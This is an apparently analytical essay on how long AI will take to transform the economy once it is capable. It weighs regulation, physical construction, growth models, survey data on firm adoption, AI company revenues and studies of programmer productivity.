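AI matched specialists at one narrow task in radiology nine years ago, but it can't yet do the whole job, so the deployment lag for that job hasn't started. The case is more useful as a warning about predicting when AI will be able to do a job, because an expert saw AI master the most visible part of radiology and mistook that part for most of the job.

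### When partly capable systems come first

The new-employee argument describes an AI that is fully capable when it arrives, but Barnett's readers also discussed less capable systems arriving first. One reader expected AI to take over one class of work at a time. AI mastered games early because a computer can simulate them exactly and score the result. The reader expected much industrial and manual work to follow, since software can model objects and machines fairly well. Work that depends on dealing with people would come last, because nobody can simulate a person.

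The order has been different so far, with coding well ahead of manual work, but the reasoning about scoring still explains a good deal. AI has advanced fastest where it can check its own results. If this continues, AI will become capable of different remote jobs at different times. It could do a programmer's whole job years before a manager's, and the deployment lag for each job would start at a different time.

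Firms that adopt AI early also do some of the preparation that is unnecessary according to the new-employee argument. A firm that already uses AI for part of a job may only have to change a setting when a better model arrives. OpenAI's researchers seem to have adopted a new model within weeks, but they had been using coding agents since at least the start of the year. A hospital that still doesn't give AI access to its data couldn't have adopted the model that quickly.

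So a capable system might need almost no adoption period in one firm and several years in another. For routine office work in firms that already use AI heavily, the premises could all hold at about the same time, and a lag of a year or two is plausible. Firms that have put off the preparation would still have to do it, starting only when the system arrived, though competition might hurry them.

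## How far regulation and physical construction slow AI's impact

A firm that is ready to use AI may still need a licence, and it may have to wait for chips, electricity or robots that aren't available yet. Regulation adds years when approval is slow, or when a law bans a use until legislators change it. Construction adds years because power stations and factories take a long time to build, and there will be few robots at first.

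### Nuclear power and competition between countries

Barnett argued in 2021 that regulation would slow AI, citing nuclear power as a precedent. He blamed burdensome rules for most of nuclear power's cost and thought that reasonably safe plants could have cost a fraction as much. One of his readers said that appropriate regulation would make nuclear power ten times cheaper than existing sources.

The commenter who expected competition to force adoption rejected the tenfold figure. Electricity from American reactors from the 1970s still cost about $29 per megawatt-hour, even though their construction costs had long been paid off. Gas plants that were also paid off produced it for $28, and solar power cost as little as $31, so even a reactor that was free to build would have saved almost nothing.

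This answers the tenfold claim well but Barnett's argument less well. Figures for paid-off plants leave out construction costs, and strict rules could have made new reactors several times more expensive than necessary even if nuclear power could never have been much cheaper than gas. But the figures support the commenter's view that countries had far less to gain from nuclear power than they would from AI.

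The two sides also disagreed about whether rivalry forces countries to relax their rules. The commenter noted that China had strong reasons to want cheap nuclear power but, according to an article he cited, had started no new plants since late 2016. Another reader blamed public fear after the 2011 Fukushima accident. China resumed construction in 2019 and has approved about ten reactors a year since 2022. The United States eventually responded to competitive pressure when, in 2025, President Trump ordered its nuclear regulator to decide on licences within 18 months. This was decades after American construction had slowed, so competition can loosen rules and still leave a long delay.

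Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, think nuclear arms control is a better comparison for AI regulation than nuclear energy is. Advanced AI could bring a decisive military advantage as well as wealth, and arms control has worked only imperfectly against incentives of that kind. They also cite England, which from the 1780s to the 1840s tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

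The argument that AI rules will be hard to enforce is strongest for rules about training. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu said the cost of training a given model fell by about 60% a year. At that rate it falls 10,000-fold in ten years, so a government would have to watch more and more people to enforce a limit. Rules about use are easier to enforce. A hospital can't hide from its regulator, and a requirement that a licensed doctor sign each diagnosis works however cheap the AI becomes. Rules about use are also the ones that lengthen the deployment lag. Clancy listed many of them, including clinical trials, planning permission and professional licences, and expected governments to update them for AI, but slowly.

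### Driverless cars

The history of driverless cars shows roughly how long engineering, permits and fleet building can each take. In 2004, no vehicle got further than eight miles in a desert race run by the US military's research agency. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in October 2020 Waymo opened a taxi service in Phoenix to the public with nobody at the wheel. Arizona had few rules against such cars, so engineering took up nearly all of the 15 years between the successful race and the Phoenix service.

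Permits caused less delay. Waymo began giving its employees driverless rides in San Francisco in March 2022, and California allowed it to charge the public for them 17 months later, in August 2023. Even counting from the Phoenix opening, the delay was under three years, and some of that may be because San Francisco was harder to drive in. Alexander's estimate that regulation held Waymo back by about five years looks too high for these two cities, though it could be too low for places that still forbid the service.

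The fleet is taking longer to build. Waymo gave about 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 and reported more than 400,000 in February 2026, when it had roughly 2,500 cars, fewer than one for every 100,000 vehicles in the United States. If the fleet doubled every nine months, as weekly rides had, it would reach a million cars in about six and a half years, 12 years after the Phoenix opening. Those cars would still be about one in 300 US vehicles, though each would carry far more passengers than a private car.

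Some of the remaining wait is also engineering, because Waymo tests its cars in each new city before opening there. Narayanan and Kapoor's two decades for driverless cars are therefore mostly development time. The part that resembles a deployment lag began around 2020 and comes mainly from building cars and preparing cities, neither of which is needed for AI that does office work.

### Rules that delayed AI in 2026

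The largest recent delay to AI construction came from Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott ordered state regulators on 3 August 2026 to stop connecting new data centres to the power grid until they had audited the projects' finances, ownership, and use of power and water. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that the grid operator, ERCOT, also postponed its first study of how much power it could allocate to each large project.

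Large users had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. Texas's record demand was 91 gigawatts, set on 22 July, according to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026). More than 1,800 projects were waiting. Developers will probably not build all of them, whatever the audit finds. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) warned landowners that a place in the queue didn't guarantee that a project would be built.

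The pause might not apply to data centres that generated all their own power, or to those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, and it didn't switch off any existing data centre. In August nobody knew how long the audit would take, and Cobler (2026), in *Data center audit lacks specifics*, reported that policy watchers doubted the audit would do much to curb growth. Industry leaders praised the audit, which could even help serious projects connect sooner if it removes speculative ones from the queue.

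A second intervention affected use directly. According to Binder, the US government put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Both these controls and the Texas pause were quick to impose, and neither was a lasting ban. They could add months to a deployment lag, or a year or two if Texas kept its pause and other states copied it.

### What automating telework would add

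Growth of 20–30% a year is hard to reach without physical work. A calculation by one of Barnett's readers seems to contradict this. It puts the gain from automating all of 2020's telework within a year at 29%, because Americans teleworked on 29% of working days.

The calculation assumes that the people AI replaces move to equally productive work. If they did no other work, the economy would produce the same amount with 29% less human work. If they found other work, the country would in effect have 29% more labour, but not 29% more machines and buildings for it to use. Labour earns about 60% of US output, so in the standard model of production, 29% more labour with the same equipment raises output by about 17%.

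Counting days probably understates the value of the work, because remote jobs tend to pay well. Erdil put jobs that people could do from home at 46% of US wages. Adding that much labour would raise output by about 25%. However, some telework in 2020 was by pupils and teachers at home during the pandemic.

However, AI could also do far more remote work than people do now. A firm might commission a hundred times as much software or market research. How much this would add to output depends on whether the firm could use the extra work without also increasing its other inputs.

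### How slow tasks limit total output

Suppose a house takes 50 days of office work and 50 days of site work. If AI makes the office work ten times faster, a house takes 55 days of labour instead of 100. The same staff can build about 1.8 times as many houses if the office workers can use the time they save to work on site. If the office work becomes instant, output doubles, and better AI can't raise it further. If the office workers can't do site work, output doesn't rise at all, because the site crew was already busy.

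Real tasks can partly replace each other. A better design, for example, may need less labour on site. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. If σ is zero, as in the example above, more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. If σ is one or higher, an unlimited amount of one task alone would make total output unlimited.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume a σ of 0.3. If AI performs a share *s* of the economy's work with unlimited productivity and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

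(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

They apply this to cognitive work, which they assume is half of what labour does and a third of the whole economy. Output rises by only about 18%. It would rise by 50% with a σ of 0.5, and more than triple with a σ of 0.75.

An 18% gain spread over five years adds about 3.4% a year. This leaves out any extra work by the people AI replaces. If they all found equally valuable work in the other two-thirds of the economy, the total gain would be nearly 80%, or about 12% a year. So under this assumption about σ, even unlimited AI for office work, adopted within five years, would not produce 20% annual growth.

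Jones and Tonetti also model automation over time, including the automation of research. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines improve throughout the economy as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% by 2040. By about 2060 it accelerates without limit, unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

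These dates are less reliable than the model's precision suggests. The fast case starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate. Jones and Tonetti estimated how much work past technology had automated by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". When they halve that estimate, their figure for how much faster machines have improved than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. They also warn that their numbers are preliminary. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor quotes 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest case, probably from a newer version, but expects at least 30%, arguing that AI will automate work sooner than the model allows.

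Clancy uses bottlenecks to explain why a century of automation didn't speed up growth. If machines take over 1% of tasks each year and the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, while research gets 1% harder each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines automated small parts of production and often required expensive changes elsewhere, while AI might automate many tasks at once. He added that bottlenecks could make growth more sudden, because automating the last slow task would release all the productivity it had held back. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of such tasks, and says this delays the large gains.

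### Robots that build robots

If physical work is the bottleneck, the lag depends on how quickly AI can automate it. The 2025 essay *the industrial explosion* describes three stages, starting with AI directing human workers and showing them how to work better. This stage could start early because it needs few new machines. The essay argues that it could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. But a tenfold rise over five years is growth of about 58% a year, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu's precedents for very fast growth are China's sustained rate of about 10% a year and a single-year rate of about 15%. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robot factories.

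Binder's more detailed estimate for the second stage uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He adds the cost of robots and chips to replace workers, then calculates how fast the system could grow if it reinvested its output. Today the economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, partly because extra factories would have no one to staff them. Robot workers would remove that limit, which is how he gets his doubling time of about a year. The doubling time stays well under two years once he allows for construction time. If half of output went to human consumption, the economy would double every 20 months.

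Those rates describe an economy that is already automated. Getting there takes longer, because robots and the machine tools that make them are scarce at first. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years (roughly 19% growth a year), then doubles again in another two. So even on the fast view, physical construction adds several years of lag after AI becomes able to do all cognitive work.

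Binder assumes that people can ease bottlenecks by doing whatever robots can't. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold gain for the same case, because it leaves out those extra workers. Binder's estimate is probably closer if the remaining task is something most people can learn, such as assembly. If the task takes ten years of training, the shortage of trained workers could last a long time.

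Binder's main assumption is that AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots. In 2023, Barnett allowed about four extra years for robots, and if developing them takes longer than that, Binder's transition starts later. The tables also leave out the time power stations spend waiting for permits. Binder expects regulation to slow deployment but not stop it, because permissive places would grow rich and others would follow. Forethought's *how fast is post agi growth*, which introduces an interview with Binder, says the annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. That is more plausible for the automated sector once it exists than for the years it takes to build.

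### How the 2023 review judged the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu assessed nine reasons why AI might never raise world growth to 30% a year, and rated how likely each was to hold on its own. They rated five "unlikely" (a 10–33% chance): regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that people can't make reliable or safe, and errors in growth statistics. They rated the other four "very unlikely" (1–10%): the difficulty of research, people's preference for human-made goods and services, the failure of past technologies to accelerate growth, and physical limits.

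They found slow automation more compelling than most of the others, especially if general-purpose robots proved very difficult to develop. Even so, they thought the slowest plausible transition from AI's first noticeable effect on the economy to full automation would take 30 to 40 years.

Several unlikely obstacles can add up to a large chance of failure. If five independent obstacles each had a 20% chance of blocking fast growth, the chance that none did would be about one in three. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the obstacles are not independent, because AI powerful enough to overcome one would probably help with the others. They conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. In the debate, Clancy estimated 10–20%, using a stricter definition that required growth to stay very high for at least ten years. He thought many small bottlenecks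 would add up even if none was decisive.

Erdil and Besiroglu's review assesses whether fast growth will happen at all this century, so a 20-year delay wouldn't count as blocking it. They accept that regulation may delay AI's economic impact, and doubt only that governments could hold growth near historical rates for several decades. Their low rating of regulation as an obstacle is therefore an argument against a 50-year lag, but not against a ten-year one.

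### Friction that rises with speed

Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that faster AI progress creates more friction, whereas most estimates treat regulation and construction as delays of a fixed length. A company that grows from a start-up into a giant within two years has to hire and reorganise so quickly that its research may suffer. Useful models also take computing power away from developing new ones. A system that can work on its own for twice as long and gets twice as much use needs four times the computing power, while efficiency gains might reduce that requirement by only a factor of three in a year. The number of chips available depends largely on decisions companies made years earlier.

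Leicht's third source of friction is public backlash. Mechanised weaving came suddenly and led to violent uprisings, while farm machinery spread slowly enough for people to move to cities and find other work. He expects politicians to restrict AI if it takes jobs quickly. The Texas pause gives this some support, since a governor who welcomes technology investment imposed it after demand for power surged and public criticism of data centres grew. Trump's rejection of new rules in September is some evidence against it, although AI had not yet displaced workers on the scale Leicht had in mind.

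Some of these frictions lengthen the deployment lag and others shorten it. When a company moves chips from research to serving customers, capability arrives later and use grows sooner, which shortens the lag. Backlash lengthens the lag if it restricts use. Leicht doesn't give a number of years, but invented figures can illustrate the effect. If AI became capable in 2036 and took six years to transform the economy, the impact would come in 2042. If faster progress brought capability forward six years, to 2030, but provoked resistance that stretched the lag to ten years, the impact would come in 2040, only two years earlier.

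Leicht concedes that AI could also reduce friction, for example by improving chip manufacturing or helping governments manage the change, but he thinks this is hard and could take a while.

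## What AI adoption since 2022 shows

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on how people and firms take up general-purpose AI. It shows how quickly AI systems have gone from first use to regular use, then to spending and measurable output. It doesn't measure the deployment lag directly, because the lag in dispute starts when AI can do most jobs, and today's systems can't.

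### What the estimates imply for 2026

Some forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, describe 2026 in detail. But most estimates of the deployment lag don't include predictions for that year, so readers have to infer them. Someone who expects a lag of about five years or less should expect spending on AI to multiply every year, and firms to go from trials to heavy use within months wherever AI already works well. They shouldn't expect many job losses yet, because they think firms will replace people once AI can do whole jobs.

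A lag of one to two decades implies widespread trials and rapid change in a few fields such as programming. Gains would be larger for individual workers than in their firms' accounts, because most firms would not yet have reorganised. People who expect a lag of several decades would predict wide but shallow use. Narayanan and Kapoor said 2027 would look much like 2025, and Hanson expects AI to take decades to noticeably affect growth or employment statistics.

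All three views are therefore compatible with ordinary national statistics in 2026. They differ more on spending and on how quickly a firm's use of AI deepens once it has started.

### First use

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). By OpenAI's count, it had 1 billion in August 2026 and 1.2 billion in late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of weekly users, were paying customers in the third quarter.

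The number of users is weak evidence for choosing among the three views, because even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can get access to AI quickly. Weekly user counts can also include people who used AI only once that week, such as to ask for a recipe.

Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, about 18% of firms were using AI in November 2025. The share was 22% by the end of July 2026, according to Tran's (2026) article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*.

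Earlier figures from the survey aren't comparable, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", whereas it now asks about "any of its business functions". On the old question, the share of firms using AI rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in a year, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). That implies just under 10% were using it in autumn 2025. The share then nearly doubled within a few months, presumably more because the wording changed than because firms rushed to adopt AI.

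The two data points from the new question allow a rough extrapolation. If adoption follows a logistic curve, the odds (the share of firms using AI divided by the share not using it) grow by a constant percentage each year. The odds rose from 18/82, or 0.22, to 22/78, or 0.28, an increase of about 28% in eight months, or 46% a year. At 90% adoption the odds are 9, about 32 times their July level, which would take about nine years to reach at that rate. Half of US firms would be using AI around the end of 2029, and 90% around 2035.

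On this curve, AI takes about eight years to go from 5% to 50% of firms, which is within the 4 to 20 years that older technologies suggest. Firms' plans also fit the curve. In July they expected AI use to rise another three percentage points within six months, and the curve gives 25% for January 2027.

But two data points are a very weak basis for a date nine years away. If the true shares were 17% and 23%, 90% of firms would be using AI in 2032, but if they were 19% and 21%, it would take until 2045. Errors of a percentage point are quite possible. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows the readings moving between 17% and 20% from December to May. The National Academies report a response rate of only around 10% for an AI supplement to the survey, though that still meant about 117,000 firms. Adoption can also reverse. Tran reports that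 firms in Montana and North Dakota expected their use to fall, because a growing number doubted they would still be using AI.

The curve also assumes that nearly every firm will eventually adopt AI. Most firms are very small, and Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* says that use didn't change significantly between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees. In the same survey, about 37% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI. The economy could change a great deal even if many small businesses never used AI. Adoption could also reach 90% of firms without much changing, because any use counts as adoption.

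Other surveys give very different adoption levels for nearly the same months. *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, found that 78% of US firms used some form of AI, according to @IT's Japanese report *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a survey of individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census answers by employment, so a firm with 1,000 workers counts for more than a firm with three.

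| Measure of use in the United States | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| Firms whose executives report using any AI technology | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 78% |

A forecaster can make adoption look slow by citing 18% or fast by citing 78%. The trend within a single survey is more informative, but it can still mislead over a few months. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reports signs of a stall in 2025. In one survey, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. In another, daily use at work was almost the same in August 2025 as a year earlier. Yet in the survey that Allen reports, work use grew fastest in the quarter that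 ended in November.

### From trials to regular use

Many firms that use AI use it for very little. In February 2026, about half of the AI-using firms in the Census survey appeared not to use it for any specified task, and most of the others said it supplemented their employees. Tran concludes that many businesses are still experimenting. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions.

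Executives don't use AI much themselves. In *Firm Data on AI*, they used it for an average of about 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it. Only 7% used it for more than five hours a week, according to klementoninvesting in *High hopes*. Average use had risen by about half in less than a year, but from a very low level.

Large organisations are adopting AI faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisations were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. If the large organisations' share also followed a logistic curve, it would reach 90% around the end of 2030, five years earlier than the Census curve for all firms.

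An organisation that reports "scaling" AI agents may be doing so in only a small part of its business. In IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of respondents across organisations of all sizes reported scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Tinkoff and colleagues say individual workers were benefiting from AI, but their organisations were still trying to capture more of those gains.

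A forecaster who expects a lag of one to two decades would predict that agents spread before firms see much of the benefit, because firms pay for reorganisation first. But the same thing would happen if the problem were capability and agents didn't work well enough. Respondents also judged for themselves what counted as scaling.

Small firms show a similar gap between using AI and building work around it. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small businesses in August 2026. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. Users were nevertheless moving to more ambitious tasks. The share applying AI to financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% to 42% in two years, while its use for writing marketing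 material fell. Owners who chose to take a business course are probably keener on new tools than most, so these figures likely overstate AI use and integration among ordinary small firms.

### Spending on AI

Spending is the best evidence for a short lag. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to the company's filing with the US securities regulator, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The latest figure equals about $68 billion a year, nearly seven times the rate at the end of 2025. Amodei had expected growth to slow somewhat from tenfold a year, but so far it has hardly slowed.

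OpenAI's revenue rose by about half from the second quarter to the third, to $10 billion, an annual rate of $40 billion. This figure is less certain than Anthropic's. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* attributes it to investor documents that the Wall Street Journal saw, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a Reuters request for comment.

Together the two companies earn about $108 billion a year, or about 0.1% of world output, which is more than $100 trillion. Anthropic values the work of the world's knowledge workers at over $40 trillion a year, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). That is about 370 times the two companies' revenue, which is the current size of the gap that Patel pointed to in late 2025.

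How long the rest of the gap will last depends almost entirely on whether growth slows. If the two companies' combined revenue kept growing by nearly 50% a quarter, it would pass $1 trillion a year in early 2028. At half that growth rate, it would reach that level in early 2029, and at 10% a quarter, in 2032. The first two dates fit Amodei's February 2026 forecast that trillions in revenue were roughly two to four years away.

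Erdil's extrapolation from revenue assumes that growth will slow, and there are already signs of this. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. Price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million, but without them third-quarter growth would still have been only about 52%. A shortage of computing power may explain more of the slowdown, since the company was paying high prices for capacity at short notice. One quarter isn't enough to show whether growth will keep slowing.

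Anthropic's customers also increased their spending quickly once they had started. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 in the past 12 months rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms need decades to get from a trial to heavy use. However, much of Anthropic's success comes from programming, and it is uncertain whether other kinds of work will follow. Revenue also doesn't measure how much firms benefit from AI.

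### From code to finished software

AI has advanced furthest in programming, so programming gives the earliest evidence of what happens after adoption. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it becomes part of the product.

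The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By April 2026, ten months after the announcement, active developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and removed company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months as a comparison group. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46.

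Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the gain came over the following months. The typical pull request got larger, so developers don't seem to have manipulated the measure by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

The company adopted AI quickly by historical standards, even though it had to change how it worked, especially how it reviewed code. But it paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for ordinary firms. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave estimated gains of only about 14–18%, and neither estimate was clearly distinguishable from zero.

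Three new models also came out during the ten months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better AI from that of practice. If practice caused most of the gain, even willing users with large budgets need most of a year to benefit fully. If better models caused it, the company adopted each one quickly and spent much of the ten months waiting for more capable AI.

AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Firms that depend on old software, as many banks and hospitals do, may therefore wait longer for the benefits.

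Writing code faster also created a backlog for reviewers. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company responded by automating much of the checking. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, but that measure could miss faults that take longer to appear.

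In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the same problem all the way to finished products, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately.

| Measure of output | Rise after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
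|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four large online stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in the three months after release hadn't risen in any. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people hadn't found them yet.

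Releases rose much less than coding because people still had to do the later steps. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage, so more code is a poor substitute for more review. Their estimate is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy, although an estimate from software may not apply elsewhere.

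This is good evidence for a lag of a decade or more, if the later steps stay as they are. But the company that He and colleagues studied removed much of its bottleneck within months by letting AI do the reviewing, and a more capable system could presumably take over more of the steps before a release. We can't tell from the GitHub data how quickly that would happen. The data also leave out most of the software that firms write for their own use, where the extra code might be more useful than another app in a crowded store.

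### Jobs and productivity

Few employers report cutting jobs because of AI. In the Census survey of February 2026, only 2% had done so. Of the small firms in Goldman Sachs's survey that used AI, 84% reported no change in their workforce, 6% had reduced it and 5% had added positions. In *Firm Data on AI*, more than 90% of firms said AI had not affected employment over the previous three years.

However, some evidence suggests that AI is already reducing hiring and employment. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 26% of small businesses had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off because of AI. Skipped hires were about four times as common as layoffs, so surveys that cover only job cuts miss most of this effect. Some large technology firms have also announced layoffs. Meta laid off 8,000 people in May and gave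 a shift to AI as the reason, according to the research institute Brookings. Critics call such explanations "AI washing", an excuse for having hired too many people earlier.

If firms mostly reduce their staff by not replacing people who leave, employment will respond slowly even to very capable AI. A firm that loses 15% of its staff each year and replaces none of them would take more than four years to halve its workforce. This lag could add several years to an impact date based on jobs without delaying one based on the work AI does.

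So far the employment evidence fits every view, because even the shortest lag would start only when AI can do whole jobs.

The effect on productivity has also been very small. In *Firm Data on AI*, 89% of firms reported no effect over the three years to 2025. The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year. A gain that small would not show up in national productivity figures, which often change by more than that from one quarter to the next. The executives surveyed answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before most of the growth in AI spending, and they may find it hard to tell how much AI added to their sales.

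The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the following three years. US executives expected 2.3%, which is less than 0.8% a year, and 60% of all the firms still expected no effect. The executives also expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. If these forecasts are right, AI will have had only a modest effect on these economies six years after ChatGPT's release. That would be evidence against the shortest lags only if AI had become able to do most jobs long before 2028, and the executives were not asked to assume this.
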